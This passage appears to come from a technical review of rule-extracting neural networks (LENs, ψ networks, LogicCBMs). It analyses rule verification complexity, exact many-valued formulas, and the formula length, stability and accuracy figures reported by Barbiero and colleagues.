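Measured fidelity covers only the samples in the test set. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) examines how hard it is to prove that a rule holds for every possible input. Its rules have the form "if the input satisfies φ, the output satisfies ψ", and the simplest type sets intervals for individual inputs and outputs. A LEN formula fits this type because "c₁ is present" means c₁ lies between 0.5 and 1. An equivalence needs two rules, one for inputs that satisfy the formula and one for inputs that don't.

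Wurm proves that checking such rules is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A counterexample is quick to verify once found, but every known method that can rule out counterexamples in all cases may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. To prove this hardness, he builds a network whose output reaches 1 only if a given logical formula can be true. Checking the rule "the output stays below 1" then settles whether the formula can be true, which is a standard hard problem.

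The result also applies to the entropy network, because multiplying its fixed relevance scores into the first-layer weights gives an ordinary ReLU network. But the networks of Barbiero and colleagues are small enough to check directly. For each pattern of active and inactive hidden units, the network is a single affine map, and finding a counterexample means solving a system of linear inequalities. With ten hidden neurons, a CUB class has at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns. If its formula joins four literals with AND, there is one region where the formula is true and four where a particular literal fails, so the check takes at most 5,120 systems. The MIMIC-II network has 20 hidden neurons and up to about a million patterns, which is still feasible. The V-Dem network has two layers of 20 neurons and up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, patterns, so it would need a method that skips most of them.

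A check over all scores from 0 to 1 would almost certainly find a counterexample, because an exact match requires the network's prediction to change at precisely 0.5 for every concept in the formula, whatever the values of the dropped concepts. It would be more useful to check only confident scores. In the example with γ = (6, 2), suppose that c₁ is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. The hidden value is then at most 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 or at least 5.4, and the cut is at 3.5. The formula "c₁" is therefore exact for all such inputs, including those that never occurred in the data. This guarantee, along with the share of real samples it covers, would be more informative to a user than an average fidelity.

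Wurm also studies whether a set of rules is free of contradictions and whether it determines the output for every input. Both questions are co-NP-hard for general interval rules. For LEN formulas in DNF, contradictions between two classes are easy to find by comparing each conjunction in one class's formula with each conjunction in the other's. The formulas overlap exactly when some pair of conjunctions contains no opposite literals. Checking that the formulas cover every input is harder, because it requires proving that the OR of all the class formulas is always true, which is co-NP-complete.

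Wurm also proves that a finite set of interval rules can determine a ReLU network's exact output for every input only if that output is constant. In any other network, there is a small region where the output varies but every rule's condition either holds throughout or fails throughout. Wurm shifts the inputs slightly within this region and obtains a different network that still satisfies all the rules. LEN formulas avoid this limit only because they describe the yes-or-no answer. They can't reproduce the score behind it, so a doctor can't tell from the formula whether the score was clear-cut or borderline.

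### When thresholding is safe

Fioravanti and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind LENs, look for networks whose Boolean formulas are exact by design. They call a function f coherent if

δ(f(x)) = δ(f(δ(x))) for every x,

where δ is the threshold. In other words, rounding the inputs first must not change the rounded output. The function min(x, y) is coherent at a threshold of 0.5, but max(0, x + y − 1) is not. For x = y = 0.6 it gives 0.2, which rounds to 0, whereas the rounded inputs (1, 1) give 1.

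They prove that applying one coherent function after another gives a coherent function again, and that the Boolean description of the whole equals the combination of the Boolean descriptions of its parts. The second property makes the mapping from networks to formulas a functor, which in category theory is a mapping that preserves composition. This property would remove the error that the ψ network accumulates when it merges the formulas of its neurons. Without coherence, the merged description can be wrong. In one of their examples, f gives 0.2 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 otherwise, and g gives 0 for an input of 0 and 1 for anything larger. Applying f and then g always gives 1, but rounding after each step turns 0.2 into 0, so the merged description gives 0 for an input of 0.

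Ordinary training does not ensure that a network is coherent, so Fioravanti and colleagues consider two repairs. One adds an input that supplies the answer wherever the function is incoherent. This input has no human-readable meaning, so the formula would contain an unnamed concept. The other repair replaces the output at the incoherent points with the output of a coherent function. A formula for the repaired function can be exact, but it describes the original network only where the repair left the output unchanged.

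They also prove that any repair that leaves coherent functions unchanged will sometimes fail to preserve composition, so repairing a whole network can give a different result from combining its repaired parts. They therefore treat all functions with the same repaired version as equivalent and define composition through the repaired versions. The theorems then hold for any function, but the guarantee still applies to its repaired version. Their experiments use synthetic tasks built from logical operators, so they don't show how much a repair would change a network trained on data like MIMIC-II.

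### Exact formulas in many-valued logic

The conflict disappears if the formula can use the scores themselves. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. This logic defines NOT x as 1 − x, x OR y as min{1, x + y}, and x AND y as max{0, x + y − 1}. The network min{1, x + y}, which had no exact Boolean formula, is "x OR y" in this logic.

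The XOR formula (c₁ AND NOT c₂) OR (NOT c₁ AND c₂) shows how the Boolean and Łukasiewicz readings differ. Suppose a network computes max{0, c₁ − c₂} + max{0, c₂ − c₁}, which equals |c₁ − c₂|. For the scores (0.6, 0.4) it outputs 0.2, which is a negative prediction. The Boolean reading thresholds the scores to (1, 0), which makes the formula true. In Łukasiewicz logic, the formula has the value 0.2, the same as the network's output. The two are equal for every pair of scores, so fidelity is 100%, and no test samples are needed to establish this.

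Zhang and Bölcskei prove that every ReLU network with integer weights, and with inputs and output between 0 and 1, has such an exact formula. For fractional weights, the logic needs an extra operation that multiplies a truth value by a constant. Their algorithm first replaces each ReLU unit with units that compute clip(z) = min{1, max{0, z}}. It then breaks down each unit by removing one input at a time, with the rule

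clip(z) = (clip(z − x) OR x) AND clip(z − x + 1),

and finally substitutes the formulas of earlier units into those of later ones. Unlike the merging in a ψ network, this substitution involves no rounding and so adds no error.

The formulas can become long because each removal replaces one clipped expression with two. A unit's formula can contain up to 2ᵐ − 1 variables, counting repeats, where m is the sum of the absolute integer weights. Repeats matter because "x OR x" in this logic means min{1, 2x}, which doesn't reduce to x. The network's architecture also affects length. Zhang and Bölcskei composed a simple hat-shaped function with itself s times. The deep network for the resulting function gave a formula of length 4ˢ, while the formula from an equivalent network with one hidden layer grew double-exponentially in s. Their experiments used this function and randomly generated formulas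 with one or three variables, far fewer than the 90 features of MIMIC-II.

An exact formula must also contain every concept that can change the network's output. In an entropy network, these include the concepts below the relevance cut, whose weights are small but rarely zero. On CUB, a single hidden unit could depend on all 108 concepts. Breaking it down would then take at least 108 removals, and the result could have up to 2¹⁰⁸ − 1 variables before simplification.

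## Length and stability of the formulas

An exact formula with up to 2¹⁰⁸ − 1 variables would be no easier to read than the network itself. The entropy network's Boolean formulas are less exact but much shorter, averaging three to four literals on MIMIC-II, V-Dem and CUB. However, retraining the network on slightly different data often gives a formula with different concepts.

### What the length figures count

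Barbiero and colleagues define length in two conflicting ways. In the text, they convert a formula to DNF and count the terms of the whole formula. The caption of their results table instead refers to the terms in each minterm. The MNIST figure settles the matter. A minterm over ten digit concepts can't have more than ten literals, but the reported length is 50, which is exactly five minterms of ten literals. PyTorch, Explain! counts in the same way and gives XOR a length of four, for two minterms of two literals. (The length function in PyTorch Explain's *Logic explanation metrics* converts a formula to DNF only if the user asks for it, so its default results aren't always comparable with the published ones.)

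The figures below are therefore totals for a whole class formula, averaged over five cross-validation folds, with standard errors:

| Task | Entropy network | Decision tree | Bayesian rule list | ψ network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 3.50 ± 0.88 | 66.60 ± 1.45 | 57.70 ± 35.58 | 20.60 ± 5.36 |
| V-Dem | 3.10 ± 0.51 | 30.20 ± 1.20 | 145.70 ± 57.93 | 5.40 ± 2.70 |
| MNIST | 50.00 ± 0.00 | 47.50 ± 0.72 | 1352.30 ± 292.62 | 96.90 ± 10.01 |
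| CUB | 3.74 ± 0.03 | 45.92 ± 1.16 | 8.87 ± 0.11 | 15.96 ± 0.96 |

The entropy network has the shortest formulas on every task except MNIST. There, the tree's formulas are both shorter (47.5 literals against 50) and more accurate (99.74% against 99.62%), which contradicts the claim by Barbiero and colleagues that no other method gives formulas that are better on both measures.

### Tree depth and the conversion to DNF

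Barbiero and colleagues limited the trees to a depth of five on the two-class tasks and 30 on CUB, to keep their rules comparable in length with those of the other methods. The limit of five was too loose to achieve this. Each path from the root of a tree to a leaf gives one conjunction, so a full tree of depth five has 32 × 5 = 160 literals, or 80 per class on average. The MIMIC-II trees come close to this, with 66.6. A full tree of depth two has only 4 × 2 = 8 literals, or four per class, which is about as short as the entropy network's formulas. The comparison doesn't include accuracy figures for such small trees, so it doesn't show that trees need long rules to do well.

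The trees' rules are also longer than they need to be. The first two conjunctions for "recover" in the MIMIC-II tree differ only in `iv_day_1_normal`, a feature that apparently concerns intravenous fluids on the first day. One conjunction requires the feature to be present and the other requires it to be absent. A tree can make such a split because the two groups have different recovery rates, even if most patients in both groups recover. Merging the two conjunctions reduces their ten literals to four: age not high, age not normal, no malignancy and no stroke. Since age has only three categories, the first two literals mean "age low", so three are enough. The V-Dem formula from the entropy network had clearly been simplified, and the trees' rules needed the same simplification for a fair comparison.

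Literals can also differ in how easy they are to interpret. Trees choose their own thresholds, and one MNIST rule requires the score for "nine" to be below 0.00002. That condition counts as one literal, just like "not nine" in a LEN formula.

The conversion to DNF is even harder on rule lists. Each rule in a list applies only if no earlier rule did. Take the list "if a and b, class 1; otherwise, if c and d, class 2; otherwise, if e and f, class 1; otherwise, class 2", which has six conditions. A mechanical conversion writes class 1 as

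(a ∧ b) ∨ (¬(a ∧ b) ∧ ¬(c ∧ d) ∧ e ∧ f).

Multiplying out the negations turns the second part into four conjunctions of four literals, which brings the whole formula to 18 literals. The condition ¬(a ∧ b) is unnecessary, because any input with both a and b is already in class 1. Without it, the formula has eight literals. In general, a two-condition rule that follows n others becomes 2ⁿ conjunctions of n + 2 literals. For n = 7 this is 128 × 9 = 1,152 literals, so a fairly short list of rules could account for most of the 1,352 literals on MNIST.

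The printed rules do contain redundant conditions. One part of the MIMIC-II rule list requires high age and "not (low age and a low SOFA score)", where SOFA is a measure of organ failure. The second condition excludes no additional patients, because a patient's age can't be both high and low. On V-Dem, the printed formula for non-electoral democracies has seven literals, and its negation needs no more than twelve, yet the reported average is 145.7. Either the other four folds averaged about 180, or the count used a longer version than the printed one. Barbiero and colleagues also left the rule lists at their default settings because tuning them would have taken too long. The published gaps therefore probably exaggerate the entropy network's advantage, although its formulas are short in absolute terms on three of the four tasks.

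### A correct rule with 45 unnecessary literals

On MNIST, the entropy network's formula for "even" is correct but ten times as long as "not one, three, five, seven or nine". Standard simplification can't produce the shorter version because it merges two conjunctions only if they differ in exactly one concept. The minterms for zero and two differ in two concepts, since each requires the digit that the other excludes. Every other pair also differs in two concepts, so nothing merges. A DNF formula that is true on exactly those five rows needs at least 50 literals.

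A shorter formula becomes possible once we use the fact that each image shows exactly one digit, so only ten of the 1,024 rows can occur. The other 1,014 are "don't care" rows, which means that the formula may give either answer there. The minterm for zero excludes the nine other digits, but every row that combines zero with another digit is a don't-care row, so the literal "zero" is enough by itself. Shortening all five minterms in this way gives

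zero ∨ two ∨ four ∨ six ∨ eight,

which also has five literals. No correct rule can have fewer. If a formula left out both an even digit and an odd digit, it would give the same answer for images of those two digits. It must therefore mention all the even digits or all the odd ones.

Better concept selection would also have shortened the formulas. If the entropy layer had kept only the five odd digits, every even image would fall on the row where all five are absent, and "even" would need one minterm of five literals. "Odd" would need five minterms of five literals each. The average length would fall from 50 to 15 without using any don't-care rows.

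Using don't-care rows is safe only if the combinations are impossible. A bird can have two colours on the same body part, for example, and the CUB formula for Bewick's wren requires both brown and black under the tail. A program that treated this combination as impossible could reduce the whole formula to "false".

Simplification can also be slow. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm first lists every conjunction that is true only on permitted rows and would become true on other rows if any literal were removed. It then looks for the smallest set of these that covers all rows with output 1. Each concept can be positive, negative or absent, so k concepts allow 3ᵏ conjunctions. This is 59,049 for ten concepts, about 3.5 billion for 20, and about 3 × 10⁵¹ for the 108 CUB attributes. The second step is a covering problem, and every known exact method for solving it can take exponential time.

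Don't-care rows make the first step harder because many more conjunctions qualify. If unseen rows count as false, a conjunction that leaves out d concepts qualifies only if all 2ᵈ rows it covers occurred with output 1. The computation required hardly matters for a class with four or five retained concepts, which is a practical benefit of the entropy layer.

### Can people handle nine terms?

In a plot of formula length against error, Barbiero and colleagues mark a length of about nine as the most that laypeople can handle. They cite research on short-term memory, including Miller's 1956 estimate of seven items, plus or minus two, and Cowan's 2001 revision to about four. Nine is the top of Miller's range. The entropy network's average formula lengths on MIMIC-II, V-Dem and CUB are below even Cowan's figure. The only other averages under nine are 5.40 for the ψ network on V-Dem and 8.87 for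 rule lists on CUB.

Limits on memory don't necessarily limit how long a formula people can understand, because they don't have to memorise a formula that is in front of them and can treat a familiar pattern as one item. The 50-literal rule for "even" is easy to understand once a reader notices its pattern, which is that exactly one digit is present and that digit is even. A much shorter mixture of ANDs, ORs and negations can take more effort.

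Ciravegna and colleagues use the same memory research to justify a different limit, of two to nine inputs per neuron. This limit doesn't keep the final formula short. On MNIST, the ψ network's formulas averaged 96.9 literals even though each neuron had at most four inputs.

None of the six metrics in the entropy paper involves people reading the formulas. In a direct test, readers would use formulas of different lengths to predict the network's answers for new cases. Some of the formulas could be faulty, to see whether readers notice. For a doctor, noticing the faults would matter more than reading quickly.

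### The rule for recovery

In the first fold, the two MIMIC-II formulas were

recover ↔ ¬liver disease ∧ ¬stroke ∧ ¬malignancy

not recover ↔ malignancy ∨ (high age ∧ ¬normal `iv_day_1`).

Both formulas have three literals and name plausible risk factors. Malignancy and stroke also count against recovery in the printed rules from the tree and the rule list, which suggests that they reflect real patterns in the data.

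The first formula, however, is far too strong as an equivalence. It predicts recovery for every patient without these three conditions, no matter how old or severely ill, and death for every patient with any of them. It leaves out the SOFA score at admission, although the score was available and the rule list uses it. In the second formula, "not normal" covers both low and high values of `iv_day_1`, which could have quite different medical meanings.

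The two formulas also conflict. An old patient with an abnormal `iv_day_1` and none of the three conditions satisfies both, while a younger patient with a stroke but no malignancy satisfies neither. Short formulas are not necessarily sensible, but readers can find these problems within a minute, which would take much longer with a tree's 67 literals.

### The rule for an albatross

The CUB formula for the black-footed albatross has six literals, none of which concerns the feet. It requires a bill about as long as the head and a solid wing pattern, and it excludes a grey upper tail, a white belly, rounded wings and a black bill.

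Four of the six literals concern features the bird must not have, because the formula only has to separate this species from the other 199. The formula for the sooty albatross, for example, requires a grey upper tail and a black bill, so excluding either feature is enough to rule that species out. The six literals therefore list differences from the other birds in the dataset, and a bird from outside the dataset could easily satisfy them.

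The other methods give different rules for the same species. The printed parts of the rule list require a striped back, while the tree's first path requires a back that is not striped. The majority vote left one label per species for each attribute, so at most one of these conditions can match the labels.

A short rule can even be wrong about the real bird. The sooty albatross formula includes "medium size, 9 to 16 inches", but adults are about twice that upper limit. The literal presumably reflects how crowd workers judged the bird's size from photographs. It can still help identify the species on CUB if the encoder reproduces their mistake.

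### Stability across five folds

To measure stability, Barbiero and colleagues counted how often the same concepts appear in a class's formulas across the five folds. PyTorch Explain describes the corresponding function as the average frequency of concepts in a list of formulas. Suppose the five formulas contain the concepts abc, abc, abc, abd and aef. Concept a appears five times, b four times, c three times, and d, e and f once each. The average frequency is 15/6 = 2.5 out of five, or 50%. If the average includes only concepts that appear at least once, as it does here, the lowest possible score is 20%.

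The reported scores, in percent, are:

| Method | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy network | 28.75 | 46.25 | 100.00 | 35.52 |
| Decision tree | 40.49 | 72.00 | 41.67 | 21.47 |
| Bayesian rule list | 30.48 | 73.33 | 100.00 | 42.86 |
| ψ network | 27.62 | 38.00 | 96.00 | 41.43 |

Barbiero and colleagues call rule lists the most consistent method, "closely followed" by the entropy network. The two are close on MIMIC-II, where the tree beats both, and they tie on MNIST, but rule lists lead the entropy network by 27 points on V-Dem and seven on CUB. Averaged over all four tasks, the entropy network comes second, with 52.6% to rule lists' 61.7%. Its second place depends on MNIST, where it scores 100% because it kept all ten digits every time. It comes third on each of the other three tasks, where the averages are 48.9% for rule lists, 44.7% for trees, 36.8% for the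 entropy network and 35.7% for the ψ network.

Long formulas also tend to score higher on this metric because they share more concepts by chance. Picking 3.5 of the 90 MIMIC-II features at random in each fold would give a score of about 22%, while picking 31, the most that a tree of depth five can use, would give about 39%. The tree's score of 40.49% is therefore not good evidence that it selects concepts more reliably than the entropy network. With the entropy network's average formula lengths, random selection would also score about 22% on V-Dem and 21% on CUB. The network's actual scores are well above chance on these two tasks, but only slightly above it on MIMIC-II.

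The metric also does not account for how a formula combines its concepts. The formulas c₁ ∧ c₂ and ¬c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ contain the same concepts, so a mixture of the two would score 100%, although they are never true together. Conversely, if c₁ and c₂ always have the same value, a method that gives "c₁" in some folds and "c₂" in others would score only 50%, although its formulas agree on every sample.

### Why equally accurate networks give different rules

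Correlated concepts make the second case likely in practice. A different random start or a few different training samples can change which of two correlated concepts the entropy penalty keeps. A three-literal rule with two interchangeable concepts for each place has 2³ = 8 equally accurate versions. If each fold chose one of them at random, the score would be about 52%. With five interchangeable concepts for each place, it would be about 30%, close to the 28.75% on MIMIC-II. Real concepts are rarely perfect substitutes, so this is only a rough comparison.

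The score is the average number of concepts per formula divided by the number of different concepts across all five formulas, so it also gives a rough count of the concepts involved. For MIMIC-II, 3.5/0.2875 is about 12, so the five formulas used roughly a dozen different features, with three or four in a typical formula. The network's accuracy varied much less, with a standard error of 1.35 percentage points. A hospital that retrained the network could get an equally short rule based on other conditions, with little change in accuracy.

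The V-Dem rules show similar substitutions between methods. For non-electoral democracies, the rule list uses three of the entropy network's five indices. It replaces the other two, equal access to power and equal distribution of resources, with freedom of association, freedom of expression and two more indices. Countries that do well on one of these indices often do well on the others, so one index can partly replace another.

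Rule lists may be more stable because their algorithm builds them only from patterns of one or two features that occur in at least 10% of the training samples. Changing the fold will rarely affect which patterns are that common.

Five-fold cross-validation probably understates the instability, because any two training sets share about three quarters of their samples. Users can test stability more thoroughly by retraining the network repeatedly. Training the entropy network on MIMIC-II and extracting the formulas took 23 seconds, so 20 runs would take less than eight minutes. By comparison, a single rule-list run on CUB took about three days. Counting how often each concept appears across runs would show which concepts are replaceable, and applying all the formulas to the same patients would show whether the replacements change any predictions.

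## Accuracy lost by the network and by the formula

Producing a short formula can reduce accuracy at two points. The entropy layer and its penalty may make the network less accurate than an unconstrained one, and the formula may be less accurate than the network it came from. Barbiero and colleagues tested both the network and the formula on their four tasks and found that the network lost almost no accuracy. The formula seems to have lost more, but they scored it with a different measure, so the size of its loss is harder to determine.

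### The cost of the entropy layer

The table gives the percentage of test samples that each method classified correctly, with standard errors over five folds. The random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees by vote.

| Task | Entropy network | Ordinary network | Random forest | Bayesian rule list | Decision tree | ψ network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.05 ± 1.35 | 77.81 ± 2.45 | 78.88 ± 2.25 | 76.40 ± 1.22 | 77.53 ± 1.45 | 77.19 ± 1.64 |
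| V-Dem | 94.51 ± 0.48 | 94.53 ± 1.17 | 93.08 ± 0.44 | 91.23 ± 0.75 | 85.61 ± 0.57 | 89.77 ± 2.07 |
| MNIST | 99.81 ± 0.02 | 99.72 ± 0.03 | 99.96 ± 0.01 | 99.80 ± 0.02 | 99.75 ± 0.01 | 99.79 ± 0.03 |
| CUB | 92.95 ± 0.20 | 93.10 ± 0.51 | 91.88 ± 0.36 | 90.79 ± 0.34 | 81.62 ± 1.17 | 91.92 ± 0.27 |

The ordinary network is not the same kind of model on every task, as Barbiero and colleagues explain in a footnote. On MIMIC-II and V-Dem, it is the entropy network with a plain linear first layer and otherwise the same settings. Comparing the two therefore measures the combined effect of the entropy layer and its penalty, which is a gain of 1.24 points on MIMIC-II and a loss of 0.02 points on V-Dem. (For V-Dem, this assumes that both networks start from the 82 indices. The paper describes the ordinary network as working directly on the input data, which could also mean the 483 indicators.)

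Neither result rules out a real loss. If the errors of the two networks are independent, the difference on MIMIC-II has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so anything from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 6.8 would fit the data. On V-Dem, the loss could be as large as 2.5 points. Comparing the networks fold by fold might narrow these ranges, but that can't be done from the published averages. The ordinary network might also have done better with its own settings, since the settings were tuned on the entropy network.

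A small loss is still plausible because an entropy layer can represent every function that an ordinary linear layer can. Results from the V-Dem grid of penalties and temperatures also suggest a small loss. Averaged over the three temperatures, network accuracy was 94.50% with the weakest penalty and 94.40% with one a thousand times stronger.

On MNIST and CUB, the ordinary network is an image model that predicts the class directly from the pixels. The entropy network has to work from concept scores, which can lower its accuracy, but its encoder also learns from concept labels that the image model isn't trained on. On MNIST, the encoder learns to tell ten digits apart, while the image model learns only "even" and "odd". The entropy network's gain of 0.09 points on MNIST and loss of 0.15 points on CUB therefore combine these effects with the effect of the entropy layer. Comparing it with a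 plain label head on the same encoder would isolate the entropy layer's effect.

The random forest is a partial substitute because it uses the concepts. On MNIST it misclassified 0.04% of the images, compared with 0.19% for the entropy network, so the concept scores contain information that the entropy network did not use. The penalty is unlikely to explain this gap, since it was close to zero on this task and the network kept all ten digits. On CUB the forest was about one percentage point less accurate than the entropy network.

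The accuracies on CUB are also much higher than in other work. The standard network here classified 93.10% of the birds correctly, compared with 82.5% for the one used by Koh and colleagues and 81.7% for the one in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026). Part of the gap may come from the five-fold design, which leaves more photographs for training than the dataset's standard split. Whatever the reason, the entropy network's 92.95% can't be compared with CUB results from other papers.

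Among the methods that produce rules, the entropy network has the highest accuracy on all four tasks. Its lead is largest over the trees, at 8.9 points on V-Dem and 11.3 on CUB. Its lead over the rule lists is between 0.01 and 3.3 points. Barbiero and colleagues suggest that neural networks generalise better because their decision functions are smooth. But they also capped the depth of the trees and left the rule lists untuned, which may matter as much. The random forest's 93.08% on V-Dem shows that combining many trees can give far higher accuracy there.

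### Why F1 and accuracy can't be subtracted

Barbiero and colleagues scored the formulas by F1, averaged over the classes. The table shows these scores in percent, with the difference from the accuracy of the model that each formula came from in brackets.

| Task | Entropy network | Decision tree | Bayesian rule list | ψ network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 66.93 (−12.12) | 69.15 (−8.38) | 70.59 (−5.81) | 49.51 (−27.68) |
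| V-Dem | 89.88 (−4.63) | 85.45 (−0.16) | 91.21 (−0.02) | 67.08 (−22.69) |
| MNIST | 99.62 (−0.19) | 99.74 (−0.01) | 99.79 (−0.01) | 65.64 (−34.15) |
| CUB | 95.24 (+2.29) | 89.36 (+7.74) | 96.02 (+5.23) | 76.10 (−15.82) |

The entropy network and its formulas are scored with different measures, so the formulas' apparent 2.29-point advantage on CUB is misleading. A decision tree and the rules extracted from it make the same predictions, so the change of measure alone explains why the rules score 7.74 points higher than the tree on CUB and 8.38 points lower on MIMIC-II.

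One cause on CUB is that the network must always name a species, whereas the formulas can all be false for a photograph. Suppose a species has 100 photographs. The network recognises 93 of them, assigns the other seven to other species, and assigns seven photographs of other species to this one. Its F1 score is 2 × 93 / (2 × 93 + 7 + 7), or 93%. A formula that is true of the same 93 photographs and no others scores 2 × 93 / (2 × 93 + 7), or 96.4%, because its only errors are the seven photographs it misses. A score of 95.24% could come from formulas that recognise only 91% of the birds, as long as they are never true of the wrong species.

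This can't explain the tree's rise, because a tree always gives exactly one answer. If its errors were spread evenly over the species, its average F1 score would be close to its accuracy of 81.62%, but it is 89.36%. Perhaps most of its wrong answers went to a few species, which would leave the others with higher scores. Or the score for each species may be the average of the F1 for the answer "yes" and the F1 for "no". With 200 species, the F1 for "no" is close to 100%, so the tree's average would be about 91%. The entropy formulas' 95.24% would then correspond to only about 90.5% for "yes".

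The entropy formulas probably score low on MIMIC-II, at 66.93%, because one outcome is more common than the other. Suppose 75 of 100 patients recover, and a rule correctly predicts 68 of the recoveries and 10 of the 25 deaths. Its accuracy is 78%, but its F1 score is 86.1% for recovery and 47.6% for death, an average of 66.8%. The formulas could therefore score this low without being much less accurate than the network. In this example, a rule that predicts recovery for everyone would have an accuracy of 75% but an average F1 score of only 42.9%, so F1 is more informative than accuracy for a doctor who wants to identify patients at risk.

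### The cost of using the formula alone

V-Dem gives the clearest estimate of what the formula loses. For both the tree and the rule list, the F1 score there is close to the accuracy, so the two measures are roughly interchangeable, and the entropy formulas score about 4.6 points below the network. The fidelity figure implies that the formula and the network disagree on 9.1% of samples. To produce a 4.6-point gap, the network must be right in disagreements that make up about 6.9% of all samples, and the formula in the other 2.2%. The network is therefore right in about three out of four disagreements.

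The same reasoning gives a loss of about 0.2 points on MNIST, which doubles the error rate from 0.19% to 0.38%. On MIMIC-II, the entropy formulas fall by about four to six points more than the rules of the tree and the rule list, which suggests a loss beyond the change from accuracy to F1. The size of this loss is uncertain because each F1 score has a standard error of about two points. On CUB, the rule list has lower accuracy than the entropy network but a higher F1 score than the network's formulas. This suggests that the formulas lose a little accuracy, even though the raw scores rise from network to formulas.

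Because of these losses, the entropy network's formulas are less accurate than the rule list on every task, even though the network itself is more accurate. The formulas are more accurate than the tree on V-Dem and CUB and less accurate on MIMIC-II and MNIST. Barbiero and colleagues fairly describe them as almost as accurate as the rules from trees and rule lists. But people who plan to classify with the rules alone gain no accuracy over rule lists by training a network first. They do get shorter rules and much shorter training times, about a minute on V-Dem compared with more than six hours for the rule list. The network's extra accuracy benefits only those who keep using the network and treat the formula as a description of it.

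On V-Dem, the formula also depends more on the training settings than the network does. Across the twelve combinations of penalty and temperature, network accuracy varied by 0.8 points and the formula's F1 score by 4.6, from 85.53% to 90.15%. The strongest penalty gave the highest average F1 score, 89.8% compared with 87.7% to 88.4% for the weaker ones. It also gave the shortest formulas, so these results show no sign of a trade-off between length and accuracy within this range.

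### Comparisons since 2021

All these results date from 2021, and the CUB figures depend on majority-vote attributes that give every species its own combination. Testing LENs on data where the concepts don't determine the class would be more informative.

Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *LogicCBMs*, but with the older ψ network instead of the entropy network. They trained it on the true concept labels of CUB, without an image encoder, and it reached 51% accuracy. Their own logic-based label head reached 64% on the same data. A simple lookup table would score 100% with majority-vote labels, so they probably used the labels of the individual photographs, which can differ between birds of one species. But 64% is well above the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues reported as the best result on per-image labels, so the two groups must have prepared the data differently.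 The result shows that a heavily pruned LEN does poorly on these data, but not how the entropy network would do, because that network doesn't limit the inputs to each neuron.

Other recent heads also use rules to make predictions. The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) builds a separate rule for each input, while the Concept Memory Reasoner (CMR) learns a set of rules and selects one for each input. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, DCR reached 19.8% accuracy on CUB and CMR reached 0.5%, the same as random guessing among 200 species. CMR's result is more likely due to a failure of training than to a limit of rules in general. Still, these results show that a head that computes with rules can lose far more accuracy than the entropy layer did.

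*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes a hierarchical version of CMR that stores learned rules for each concept in terms of other concepts. A neural attention mechanism picks the most relevant rule, and the model then applies it exactly. Readers can therefore always see the formula that produces the answer, but not why the model chose it, because the choice also depends on an embedding, a list of unlabeled numbers.

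### LogicCBMs: gates followed by a weighted sum

In a LogicCBM, logic gates replace the hidden layers that a LEN has to translate into a formula. Vemuri and colleagues place a layer of "logic neurons" between the concept scores and the classes. Each neuron receives two concepts and can act as any of 16 gates, including AND, OR, XOR and IMPLIES. The gates work on scores between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent can adjust them. For example, XOR of scores a and b is a + b − 2ab. The neuron learns a probability for each gate, multiplies each gate's result by its probability, and outputs the largest product. A linear layer adds the neurons' outputs, with a learned weight for each neuron and class. The researchers pair the concepts at random because learned pairs did no better.

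The label on a neuron can be less definite than it looks. Suppose a neuron gives probability 0.7 to XOR, 0.2 to OR and 0.1 to AND:

| Scores | XOR | OR | AND | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.74 = 0.52 | 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.02 | 0.52, from XOR |
| a = 0.9, b = 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.13 | 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.20 | 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.08 | 0.20, from OR |

The same neuron acts as XOR for one input and as OR for another. It has a fixed meaning only if one gate has nearly all the probability.

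The accuracies below are percentages on validation data, averaged over three training runs. AwA2 contains photographs of animals. CIFAR100 contains small images of 100 kinds of object, and a language model supplied its concepts.

| Label head | CUB | AwA2 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75.20 | 88.81 | 55.39 |
| Linear, with thresholded concepts | 63.57 | 82.97 | 47.40 |
| Ordinary network with hidden layers | 72.63 | 89.15 | 65.00 |
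| LogicCBM | 81.13 | 90.04 | 68.46 |

LogicCBM has the best result on all three datasets. On a fourth, with more than 500 kinds of scene, it only matched the linear head, at about 85%. The row with thresholded concepts shows that replacing scores with true or false lowers the linear head's accuracy by 6 to 12 points. A LEN formula discards the same information. LogicCBM keeps the scores, which may be one reason it does well.

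Some of LogicCBM's accuracy probably comes from sources other than its gates. On CUB, it reached 81% from an encoder's concept scores but only 64% from the true concepts. If the two experiments are comparable, the scores must contain information about the species that the concept labels don't. Earlier work on concept bottleneck models showed that joint training encourages this, and LogicCBM trains its encoder and label head together. A gate labelled "grey XOR olive belly" may then depend on more than those two colours.

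Vemuri and colleagues also tried a smaller set of eight gates, without XOR and IMPLIES, and accuracy on CUB fell to 63.32%. They conclude that a varied set of gates is important. However, the linear layer can rebuild XOR from simpler gates, since a + b − 2ab is a weighted sum of a, b and "a AND b". The smaller set therefore loses nothing in principle if enough neurons share the same pair of concepts. The drop, to well below the linear head's 75.20%, may be due more to the number of neurons or the difficulty of training them.

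When a class follows a short logical rule, LogicCBM's gates can express it compactly. On a task where the class is the XOR of three concepts, LogicCBM learned c₁ ⊕ c₂ ⊕ c₃ with 48 parameters. DCR needed 783 parameters and a formula in AND, OR and NOT, the operators LENs also use. Written with those operators, the rule takes four minterms of three literals each. On synthetic images whose classes follow known rules, LogicCBM recovered the rules and made no errors, while DCR misclassified between 0.4% and 1.7% of the images in the cases reported.

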